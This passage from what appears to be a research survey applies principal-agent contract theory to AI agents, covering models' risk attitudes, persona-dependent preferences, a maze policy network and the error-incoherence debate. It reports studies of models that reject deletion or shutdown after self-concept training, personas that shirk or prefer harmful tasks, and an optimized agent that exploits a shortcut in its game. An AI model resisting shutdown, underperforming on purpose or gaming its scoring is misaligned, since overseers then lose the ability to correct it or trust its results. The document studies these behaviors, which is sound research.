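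Imitation is a less convincing explanation for newer models. A model that copied the best-known human studies by default should have a λ near 2. Yee and Koh suggest that training texts usually present biases as mistakes, and that models have learned to avoid these biases. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that some models copied loss aversion from papers describing it as a bias, unless the instruction to rely on the paper overrode what they had learned.

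Mikaelson and colleagues favor a different explanation for the recent trend, that models treat the question as a textbook problem and calculate the expected value. This would make a model risk-neutral, and also stable, because the calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded. Older models came closer to risk neutrality when they saw all the offers together or wrote out their reasoning, and both conditions make the calculation easier.

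Mikaelson and colleagues had two other language models classify the written reasoning behind the 13,538 choices that departed from expected value and a sample of those that followed it. Most of the older models had calculated the expected value correctly but then chose based on the story instead, so the ability to calculate is not what changed. Among choices that followed expected value, the share whose reasoning never engaged with the story rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. The researchers acknowledge that written reasoning may not show what determined the answer, but the choices themselves support the same conclusion.

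On this account, GPT-5.6 has a constant method, not a constant set of values. It treats money, crops and its own autonomy alike, as amounts to maximize. A principal can predict its choice when her terms state the amounts and the odds, but she learns little about what it would do if her terms left them out.

A model could still have a lasting disposition, and Opus 5 is the best candidate. Every story that affected it made it more cautious, and it gave reasons that fit the case, such as the harm a shortfall would do to retired teachers. But any disposition it has is mixed with a strong sensitivity to format. Its certainty equivalent for a plain gamble changed by 1.46 tokens with the layout of the offers, more than it changed between choosing for itself and choosing for a person.

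A model's caution can be stable when a prompt is reworded. In stories where the low outcome triggers a stated consequence, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, rewording moved the certainty equivalent by only 1–6% of the distance between the two outcomes. The shift was 15–24% when the model had to judge for itself how bad the low outcome was. Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively conclude that a model is stable when the prompt leaves it one obvious rule to follow, whether or not that rule is to maximize expected value. If so, a principal could make a cautious agent more predictable by stating the consequences of failure.

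The measurement method can also create or remove a bias. Marks and Vollberg asked models to rate how good or bad a gain or loss would feel, without claiming that the models feel anything. When Gemini 3 Flash rated each outcome in a separate prompt, it put gains of £6 to £12 at the top of the scale but equal losses only about halfway to the bottom. This is the reverse of loss aversion. A model trained only to predict text showed a similar pattern, which suggests that the pattern comes at least partly from the training text.

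GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 also rated gains more strongly than losses when each prompt contained one outcome. When they rated all the outcomes in one prompt, their ratings became almost proportional to the amount of money. The asymmetry disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed slightly for Kimi K2.5. A researcher could therefore estimate a λ below 1 for Kimi K2.5 by presenting outcomes one at a time, or slightly above 1 by presenting them together.

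Each of these explanations can be true of different models, or of one model given different prompts. To tell whether a choice reflects a disposition or a calculation, researchers need choices where the model can't easily do the calculation. Mikaelson and colleagues used only gambles with two equally likely outcomes of stated size. They caution that answers to such questions may not predict whether a model acting as an agent takes risks, such as cheating on a task's scoring, when nobody has told it the odds.

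## Personas compared with the several-selves model

Describing a different investor in the prompt changed the λ measured in language models. One explanation is that each description brings out a different persona with its own stable preferences. If so, a principal could treat the model as an agent made of several selves who want different things and take turns acting. To write a contract, she has to know which selves exist, which of them accepts her offer and what causes a switch between them.

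### How a language model comes to enact personas

Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. From many such texts, it learns to imitate a wide range of characters. This learning begins early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports internal patterns corresponding to character traits within the first 0.22% of one model's training on text. Researchers could still use these patterns to steer the model after its later training.

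Developers then train the network on conversations between a user and an assistant, and reinforce the answers they prefer. Marks and colleagues argue that this stage mainly refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine what a chatbot does. They treat each training example as evidence about what the Assistant is like.

The persona account can explain why models trained to write insecure code also began to express a desire to harm people, but did not when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. Someone who puts flaws into code unasked is probably malicious or incompetent, while someone who does so on request is only following instructions. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is.

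*R²A* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula. With a list of separate personas z, it becomes

P(response | context) = Σ q(z | context) × P(response | context, z)

Here q is the probability that the context brings out persona z, and the second factor is the probability that this persona gives the response. With enough personas, the formula can fit any behavior, so it helps a principal only if each persona is stable. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes stability in its definition of a persona. A persona may act differently at work and among friends, but its values must stay the same, so that persona and situation together predict behavior.

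### Separate preferences for each persona

The most direct test comes from Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They wrote prompts that gave the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B one of six personas:

- a mathematician;
- a strategist who wants power;
- a contrarian;
- a slacker who avoids effort;
- an evil character who enjoys cruelty;
- Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences.

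Without a persona prompt, the model acted as the Assistant. Each persona repeatedly chose which of two tasks to complete. The tasks came from a pool of 6,000 that included everyday requests, mathematics problems and requests for harmful content. The researchers fitted a separate utility function to each persona's choices, using the same method as *Utility Engineering*.

The seven utility functions differed widely. The two most similar, those of the mathematician and the strategist, had a correlation of only 0.51. The evil persona's utilities had a weak negative correlation with the Assistant's (−0.146). The neutral prompt "You are a helpful assistant" barely changed the Assistant's utilities (correlation 0.975). One utility function fitted to all of Gemma's choices would therefore average over personas with different preferences.

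Gilg and colleagues also examined how the network represents these preferences. They trained a linear probe, which predicts a task's utility from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity after it has processed the task. They fitted the weights to the Assistant's utilities, and the probe's predictions for new tasks correlated with those utilities at 0.867.

The researchers then applied the same probe while Gemma enacted other personas. If the probe had learned only what the Assistant prefers, its predictions would have correlated at about −0.146 with the evil persona's utilities. The actual correlation was +0.243. The probe's ratings had shifted toward the evil persona's preferences, even though it was trained only on the Assistant. The researchers repeated the test with probes trained on each of the seven personas. In all 42 combinations, a probe trained on one persona predicted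 another's utilities better than the similarity of their preferences would imply.

The personas therefore seem to share part of an internal signal for how much the active persona favors a task. The shared part is modest for the evil persona, since a correlation of 0.243 accounts for about 6% of the variation in its utilities.

The signal can affect choices as well as predict them. When the researchers strengthened it for one task and weakened it for the other, the six personas' rate of choosing the first task rose from about 5% to about 95%. The researchers could even make the evil persona choose a helpful task. But removing the signal entirely left 98–99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, so other mechanisms in the network must also be able to produce these choices.

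A signal shared across personas doesn't imply that they share values. Gilg and colleagues looked for preferences underlying all the personas by examining the part of each probe's predictions that neither the persona it was trained on nor the persona it was predicting could explain. If the Assistant were the real agent behind the others, this remainder should have resembled the Assistant's preferences most. Instead, it resembled the mathematician's most and the Assistant's second most, with Aura's and the strategist's about as close as the Assistant's. The researchers found no clear sign of preferences independent of persona.

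Most of this evidence comes from prompted personas in one model. On the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, changing the signal hardly affected choices. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen to be a sadist instead of prompting it, neither the Assistant's probe nor the sadist's worked on the other persona (correlations of −0.10 and 0.05, respectively). Probes did transfer to eleven characters that other researchers had fine-tuned into the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Gilg and colleagues suggest that small models may compress different personas' preferences into a shared space that larger models don't need. The finding that personas have different preferences is better supported, because the fine-tuned sadist also ranked harmful tasks high and mathematics low.

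### No fixed list of selves

The economic models usually have two selves, and a principal can study both. A language model can have any number of personas, because anyone can add a new one by writing a paragraph. Gilg and colleagues measured 15 personas and Aura before choosing six that differed enough from one another.

Personas also lack sharp boundaries. In one experiment, researchers changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, for example from finding talks about AI fascinating to finding them dull. In 36 of 40 such comparisons, the probe's rating changed more for the task matching the changed sentence than for any of the 49 others. It is unclear whether the two versions of a biography describe two personas or one persona with different interests.

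The same persona description can also produce different behavior in different models. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 personas to four small open-weight models. Each persona played 15 rounds against a partner run by GPT-4.1 mini. Each player got 3 points if both split and 1 if both stole. If only one stole, that player got 5 and the other got nothing. Stealing therefore earned more points in any single round, whatever the partner did.

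Both players split in about 74% of rounds. Personas described as self-interested or analytical stole from a cooperative partner more often than the others, although the payoffs were the same. But phi4 and Ministral cooperated almost regardless of the persona, while the two Gemma models varied much more. Leon and colleagues acknowledge that this makes it hard to separate the persona's effect from the model's default behavior. The analytical group also had only two personas, and the partner's prompt didn't specify a fixed strategy.

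A larger study found persona effects in every model it tested, but the effects again varied widely between models. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) analyzed 145,090 posts and comments by agents with assigned personas. A classifier identified the right persona out of 43 from a single text 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% by chance. Personas were easiest to recognize in Gemma's texts and hardest in Qwen's. Gilg and colleagues' strongest results may therefore come from an unusually adaptable family of models. A recognizable persona may also differ from others only in what it talks about, while making the same choices.

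### Who accepts the contract

In most several-selves models, a patient self signs the contract, knowing that it will share control with an impulsive one. Whether a language model has anything like this patient self depends on what lies behind its personas. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one extreme, the network is an agent with its own goals that merely plays the Assistant. At the other, it resembles an operating system that runs characters and has no goals. On an intermediate view, training produces a simple router that selects which persona appears.

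Only the first view includes a lasting self separate from the personas, and the evidence for it is ambiguous. In one experiment, a user said it would give Claude Sonnet 4.5 a task the model liked if a coin came up heads and a harmful task if it came up tails. The model then had to continue the user's message instead of answering it, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect appeared across 50 versions of the prompt. Before its assistant training, the same network usually gave the two outcomes about equal odds.

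The Assistant's preferences thus influenced text not written in the Assistant's voice. This could mean that the network itself has acquired those preferences, or that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters. Marks and colleagues don't think their evidence shows which explanation is right.

The router view poses a different problem for a principal. Marks and colleagues imagine a network with two personas: Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows about events only up to 2020. If developers trained the network to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to switch to Bob whenever the subject came up, and no persona would be lying. A network could similarly switch to a less capable persona for tedious jobs. The principal would get poor work, but her incentives could not change a persona's decision to shirk, because no persona would have made one.

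Training can also affect what a model treats as itself. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on 1,200 questions and answers about what "I" refers to. Different versions were trained to identify with their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Although the training texts contained no wishes or value judgments, versions that identified with their weights rejected a plan to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the original models. Versions that identified with their running process were 52 points more likely to reject a plan to end it. In most cases, the training did not make a version more protective of anything else.

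A principal could therefore find a lasting self in one model but not in another, depending on how developers trained each one. Hao and Ho measured answers to hypothetical proposals, so their results don't show that any of these selves would control the model's behavior in a long job.

### Foresight, memory and shared payoffs

A sophisticated agent considers how his later selves will behave when he chooses today. To find out whether personas can do this, researchers could ask one persona which tasks another would choose and compare its forecasts with the other's actual choices. Gilg and colleagues did not run this test. The network that enacts the Assistant can also enact the slacker, so it has the information needed for a good forecast. But the Assistant would have to foresee that the slacker will appear, which may depend on text that a user has not written yet.

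Personas in the same conversation share its text as a kind of memory. Jia, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Complex Behaviors*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one personality for several exchanges and then instructed it to adopt another. Its later behavior reflected both personalities. This differs from models in which the hot self takes over completely, and it means the order of personas can matter. Jia and colleagues studied switching only in this model because their method failed to give the other model they tried any personality. Across separate conversations, personas share nothing unless the software stores earlier text and puts it back into the prompt.

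Several-selves models also require the selves to have some stake in each other's payoffs. For example, a worker accepts low pay now for a promotion later because he expects to be the one who benefits. Hao and Ho asked five AI models whether an identical copy running elsewhere was the model itself, and whether they would approve their own shutdown if a substitute took over the work. They averaged the results over the five models.

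| What the model learned that "I" refers to | Says an identical copy is itself | Approves replacement by an identical copy | Approves replacement by an unrelated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | Under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Its weights | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Its goal | 80% | 95% | 52% |

Models that identified with their running process never said the copy was themselves. A reward that arrives next week would go to a different running process, so such a model might not count it as its own. These copies had the same preferences as the original, which makes them an easier case than two personas who want different things. If the Assistant accepted a deferred reward and the evil persona were active when it arrived, the two might not agree that it was a reward.

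### What brings out a persona

In cue-triggered models, a known cue puts a known self in control. Explicit persona prompts come closest to this, but they don't always work. When Gilg and colleagues prompted a language model to adopt an evil persona, it preferred harmful tasks when choosing between two options. In open-ended conversation, the same prompt produced no compliance with harmful requests until the researchers strengthened the preference signal. In one reply, the model said it was a harmless AI assistant and refused to play the part. The persona the principal gets can therefore depend on whether she asks the model to choose between tasks or to do one.

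A prompt can change how a model behaves even if it doesn't tell the model to become someone else. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had a language model shop for headphones on behalf of customers willing to pay between $50 and $500. Some prompts described the customer's life without mentioning a price, while others stated the budget and told the model to keep it secret. A second language model then read the conversation with the seller and estimated the most the customer would pay. For each extra dollar the customer was willing to pay, the estimate rose by $1.00 when the prompt described the customer's life, but by only $0.21 when it stated the budget.

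When Alavi and Nozari removed clues such as the customer's job from the conversation, the first figure fell only to $0.93, so the description must have affected how the model shopped. The comparison with a stated budget is less clear, because a model that keeps a secret should also produce a low figure.

A model can also drift away from the Assistant, its usual character, without being instructed to. According to Marks and colleagues, some kinds of conversation, such as emotional ones, can cause this drift. *The Assistant Axis* concludes that training moves models toward the Assistant but ties them to it only loosely. A principal who can list the prompts she intends to use still can't list every conversation that might cause a model to drift.

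### A bonus that one persona ignores

In the opening example, a bonus of 3 was enough to get high effort from a standard agent. Suppose the Assistant responds to the bonus the same way, but in 30% of jobs a slacker persona is active instead, which ignores the bonus and does nothing.

| Bonus | Share of jobs with the slacker | Share of jobs with high effort | Principal's profit per job |
|---|---|---|---|
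| 3 | 30% | 70% | 2.45 |
| 4 | 30% | 70% | 1.87 |
| 6 | 30% | 70% | 0.70 |
| 3 | 15% | 85% | 2.98 |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 3.50 |

A bonus of 3 satisfies the Assistant's incentive constraint, but it produces high effort in at most 70% of jobs. A larger bonus would make the Assistant's work more expensive without raising this share, because the Assistant already works hard and the slacker ignores the money. Halving the slacker's share of jobs, however, is worth about 0.5 per job to the principal, and eliminating it is worth 1.05.

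A bonus helped in the earlier example of the agent who left his phone at home, but only because one of his selves foresaw the problem, cared about losing the bonus and could avoid the cue. A language model's Assistant usually can't control what users will write next. A bonus could work this way only if the Assistant met all three conditions, for instance because the software let it edit its own later instructions.

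The result also depends on the slacker ignoring the bonus completely. If the slacker instead finds effort twice as costly as the Assistant does, a bonus of 4 gets moderate effort from it. The principal then earns 2.47, hardly more than the 2.45 she earns with a bonus of 3. To get high effort from both personas, she would have to pay 6 and would earn only 1. Personas can also differ in ability, which a bonus can't change. When Jia and colleagues made their model highly extraverted, its accuracy on questions designed to expose invented details about images fell from 40.6% to 14.1%.

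A principal who sees high effort in 70% of jobs can't tell from that alone whether she faces two personas or one agent who makes mistakes. She can find out by raising the bonus. If the agent makes mistakes according to a quantal response model with a precision of 20, it chooses high effort 70% of the time at a bonus of 3.13 and 98% of the time at 3.60. With the two personas, the share stays at 70%.

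This test assumes that the terms don't affect which persona appears, but changing the bonus or its description could change the mix of personas. Zhou and Ackerman's appeal for effort improved the models' work, while promised rewards did not. If a larger bonus raised effort, the principal would have to check whether a smaller bonus described in the same words worked just as well.

The 30% figure is invented, and the experiments provide no real estimate. Gilg et al. and Leon et al. assigned personas through prompts, so they did not measure how often a slacker persona appears unprompted. A principal would have to estimate that rate from a sample of ordinary jobs.

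If the principal writes the whole prompt, she can reduce the share by leaving out descriptions that bring out the wrong persona. If users write part of it, she may have to change the model instead. *The Assistant Axis* reports that keeping models' internal activity within the range typical of the Assistant stabilized them, even when users tried to bring out a harmful persona. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) aims to train a model so that a chosen persona is hard to bring out even when prompted for it. Both methods require access to the model's internals or its training, which a principal who only rents the model may not have.

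## Trained policies observed at work

Most of the evidence on language models comes from asking them to choose between options described in text. Researchers have also watched what trained networks do. One of the most detailed early studies examined a small network that solves mazes.

### The maze and the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that another team had trained to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. After training, when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the network sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes went to the top-right corner, and sometimes reached neither.

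Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the network had to choose between the two destinations at some square. They tried to predict its choice from three distances: from the corner to the cheese, and from the decision square to the cheese, both in steps and in a straight line. Their predictions were right in 82.4% of new mazes, while always guessing "cheese" was right in 71.4%. Using the distances therefore eliminated about 38% of the errors, which shows that the choice was far from random but leaves much of it unexplained.

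A standard agent that liked both the cheese and the corner, and disliked walking, would also prefer nearby cheese. But it would count steps, because straight-line distance ignores walls. Straight-line distance helped predict the network's choice even after the researchers controlled for steps. They conclude that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it, much as a cue brings out the impulsive self in some economic models. Results were mostly similar in more than a dozen other networks trained with the cheese in different regions.

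The researchers also found that, about halfway through the network, 11 of the 128 grids of internal activity tracked the cheese's location. When they replaced the activity in these grids with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of 200 mazes, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. Changing one of 32,768 numbers was often enough to send the network to a spot the researchers had picked, although this was harder for spots far from its usual path to the top right. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so other parts of the network must also track it.

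A principal can't motivate this network by promising it a larger reward for reaching the cheese, because its only input is the maze. But she can move the cheese closer, edit the network's activity, or retrain it with the cheese in more places.

### Rules triggered by context

Mini and colleagues' results fit shard theory, which Alexander Turner, one of the maze researchers, had developed with Quintin Pope. According to the theory, each reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, in the kind of situation where it occurred. Training may therefore produce a collection of heuristics triggered by context instead of a single goal. In the maze, these might be "go to the cheese if it is near" and "otherwise go to the top right". *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) cites an overview of shard theory from August 2022.

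*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) makes a similar claim about people. In its theory, nobody computes a numerical reward or utility. People's goals change with the situation and with their social role, and they act by completing familiar patterns. The paper tries to show only that a simpler theory can explain as much as reward-based theories, not that those theories fit the data worse. It also argues that pattern completion can simulate basic parts of a reward-based theory. A theory this flexible helps a principal only once someone specifies which situations trigger which goals, as the maze study did for one network.

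One objection is that heuristics like these are typical of weak systems, and that more capable systems become more goal-directed. To solve an unfamiliar problem, a system has to combine many steps that serve the same end, and a rule triggered at the wrong moment can ruin the result. A commenter on RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes this argument and adds that AI companies are deliberately training for coherence over long tasks. Another commenter replies that an organization can become more capable while its parts work together less well, and says this happened to Google as it grew from fewer than ten employees.

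An agent could pursue one goal consistently throughout a long job and still pursue a different goal when the next prompt is worded differently. A principal could then rely on the agent to finish a job it had started, but could not use a single utility function to predict which goal it would pursue next.

### Systematic and random errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether language models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving inconsistently. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

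error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance.

In the coding tasks, software tests check the agent's work. If the agent passes a test with probability p, its error is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so the random share is p, the chance that the agent would pass a failed test if it tried again. Over many tests, the random share is roughly this chance averaged over all the failures. An agent that fails the same tests every time has a random share of 0.

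The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier, on science questions, general knowledge, coding and questions about AI safety. In general, the random share of the models' errors rose as they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Since harder questions require more reasoning, the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were more random. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced the random share for every model except Sonnet 4.

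The post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* points out that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. The link between longer reasoning and inconsistency could then come from the questions rather than the models. This weakens the claim that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, but a principal could still treat unusually long reasoning as a warning sign.

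Model size had a less consistent effect. Among Qwen3 models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones made fewer errors. The random share of their errors fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a step-by-step optimization procedure. As network size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that the networks learned the right objective before they could pursue it reliably.

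RobertM argues that the abstract of Hägele and colleagues' paper emphasizes cases where larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments coherence stayed the same or improved with size. For Gemma 3, the random share of error fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent" in their online summary.

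RobertM's more important objection is that the random share ignores the size of the error. Suppose a model's total error falls from 0.5 to 0.01 while the random share rises from 40% to 90%. The model has become less coherent by this measure, even though its random error has fallen from 0.2 to 0.009. In a reply, the paper's side accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the researchers measured.

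The results don't refute the view that capable systems become better at pursuing goals. An agent with a 1% chance of making a fatal mistake at each step completes a 69-step task half the time. If that chance falls to 0.5%, it completes a 138-step task just as often, even if all its remaining mistakes are random.

The measure also can't distinguish a single wrong goal from a set of context-triggered heuristics. A network that always goes to the corner in one maze and always to the cheese in another behaves consistently in both, so its failures count as bias. A low random share is therefore not evidence of a coherent utility function. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, argues that a model secretly pursuing its own goal would also show up as bias, because it would consistently produce an outcome nobody intended. This holds only if the test includes situations where the model acts on that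 goal.

### Why the kind of error matters for a contract

A principal can often adjust a contract to correct for a bias. If she knows that the agent in the opening example underestimates his chance of success, she can pay the higher bonus of 3.33 and keep 3.22, slightly less than the 3.5 she would keep if he judged the odds correctly.

Now suppose he does judge them correctly, but in a random fifth of jobs something goes wrong and the result is worth 0 however hard he works. The bonus has to rise to 3.75, because effort now raises his chance of earning it by less. His average pay is still 2.5, but the principal keeps only 2.3 because she loses a fifth of the output. A larger bonus would not recover this loss unless it made the mistakes rarer.

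The principal may be able to reduce random errors by having the agent repeat the job. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. In the invented example in the next table, an agent makes the wrong yes-or-no decision in 20% of jobs. Each mistake costs her 10, each run costs 0.3, and a human check costs 3 and catches every mistake. A bias here is an error the agent always makes on one known type of job and never on others.

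| What the principal does | Cost per job if errors are random | Cost per job if errors are a bias |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the agent once | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| Runs it three times and takes the majority decision | 1.94 | 2.90 |
| Has a person check every job | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Has a person check only the type of job the agent gets wrong | Not possible | 0.90 |

Repeating the job and taking the majority result is the cheapest of these options if errors are random, but it wastes money if they come from a bias. It also doesn't help after the agent has done something irreversible, such as sending a payment. Once the principal knows about a bias, she can target her checks, but this is much harder if the agent follows many context-triggered heuristics, because she then has to discover which contexts cause errors.

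Some errors that look random may have a cause the principal can remove. The forum post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* suggests that agents often lose track of their instructions during long tasks, and that restating the goal just before a decision would help. The post proposes an experiment to check this but reports no results.

### Agents trained on the contract

Agents that learn from a contract's payoffs can come much closer to the standard model. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, an agent answers questions by choosing a cheap or an expensive language model and deciding how many tokens to spend. It receives a share α of the value produced, measured by accuracy, and pays for the tokens. Apart from a start-up phase, x tokens give an accuracy of

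M(1 − e^(−kx))

where M is the language model's highest possible accuracy and k determines how quickly it gets there. The agent should buy tokens until the next one costs as much as it earns. If there is only one language model and each token costs c, the principal's best share is √(c/(Mk)). With two, the agent should switch to the expensive one once its share is high enough.

The agent trained for 2,000 rounds on shares drawn at random between 0 and 1. For two Llama models answering mathematics questions, theory predicted that the agent would switch between them at a share of 0.367, and it switched at 0.409. For most other pairs, the switch also came within about 10–15% of the predicted share. Where theory predicted that one language model would always be better, the agent learned to use only that one.

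Even a small gap between the predicted and actual switching points can reduce the principal's profit. The paper's fitted curves imply that her best offer to the Llama agent is the predicted switching point, 0.367, which should earn her 44.6. But at that share the trained agent still uses the cheap model, and she earns only 30. She has to offer 0.409 to get it to use the expensive model, which earns her 42.3. She can discover this by experimenting with different shares, but not by relying on the theory.

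The trained agent is a simple learning algorithm, not a neural network. It estimates the payoff of each option from α and its logarithm, the same terms that appear in the theory's solution. This makes the close match less surprising, although a version without these terms learned similar behavior more slowly.

Three language models also made the agent's decisions, with no training on the contract but with a record of the last 20 rounds. They chose the expensive model more often as the share rose, as theory predicts. But all three used too few tokens, and two chose the expensive model too often at low shares.

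Some language models follow incentives very closely without contract-specific training if the prompt states the payoffs. In a game from Malenfant (2026), *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, an agent can either take a reward of 0.35 for itself or look up a danger that threatens its partner, which reduces its own reward by k. In one test with a scripted partner, looking up the danger guarantees a team reward worth α to the agent, so a self-interested agent should look it up only if α is greater than 0.35 + k.

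Malenfant tested five models, each on 3,015 decisions. The average difference between the predicted switching point and the actual one was 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5 looked up the danger more than half the time at every combination of cost and share. All five models correctly identified which option paid more in at least 99.7% of cases.

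Opus scored well, but some of its behavior was unusual. It looked up the danger in 14.8% of decisions where doing so would bring a small net loss, but in 46.3% of all decisions where it would bring a net loss. It must therefore have looked up the danger more often when the loss was larger, which is the opposite of what quantal response predicts. In their written reasons, Fable and Opus sometimes acknowledged the loss but gave priority to protecting the partner.

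A fixed concern for the partner doesn't explain Fable's behavior across both versions of the game. With the scripted partner, Fable looked up the danger in 97.9% of the decisions where this was against its interest. In the full game, where both players make real decisions, it did so in 55.6% of cases when looking was free and 5.6% when it cost 0.15. Sol also behaved differently in the full game. If both players look up the danger, each has a selfish reason to stop once the cost exceeds 0.15, but they are better off if both continue until it reaches 0.30. At a cost of 0.30, Sol still looked it up 70% of the time.

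These tests attach payoffs to explicit options, so they are much like the choice tests. Incentives had less effect on the quality of work in the essay competition, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* reports a similar result. In 240 runs with two language models on 60 tasks, describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success. Changing the agent's computing resources raised success on the hardest group of tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. This shows that the agent had room to improve, but more resources make an agent more capable, not necessarily more motivated.

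### Outside the trained range

*Contracting for LLM Delegation* trained its agent on shares from 0 to 1 and tested it within that range. Token prices were fixed during training, and the agent doesn't receive them as an input. If the price of the expensive Llama model's tokens doubled after training, the agent should switch to that model at a share of about 0.89, according to the fitted curves, but it would still switch at 0.409. At a share of 0.6, it would earn about 17 instead of 25. The principal would gain more accurate answers at the agent's expense. An agent that fits the standard model under one set of prices may therefore be easy to exploit under another.

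Malenfant's game directly tests what happens when conditions change. An optimization method called GEPA repeatedly rewrote Muse's instructions to improve its score, without changing the model's weights. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the share of cases in which Muse looked up the danger fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The unsafe option in these games always had the highest stated value, so an agent could choose correctly by taking the second-highest, without looking up the danger.

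Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed this pattern but kept the same instructions, and to 0% when he reversed it so that the lowest-value option was unsafe. A principal who paid for team success would have seen perfect results during training and might have concluded that her contract was producing the effort she wanted. The maze network's training had the same weakness, because heading for the top right usually brought it close to the cheese.

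Malenfant then developed another method, CREDIT, which trains agents on pairs of cases that look identical but have different unsafe options, so an agent can't identify the danger from the stated values. It rewards an agent for looking up the danger only to the extent that this improves the outcome. All five models he trained this way kept looking up the danger when the pattern changed. Muse and Opus also passed on the warning and acted on it almost perfectly, but the three smaller open-weight models often failed to use the warnings they received.
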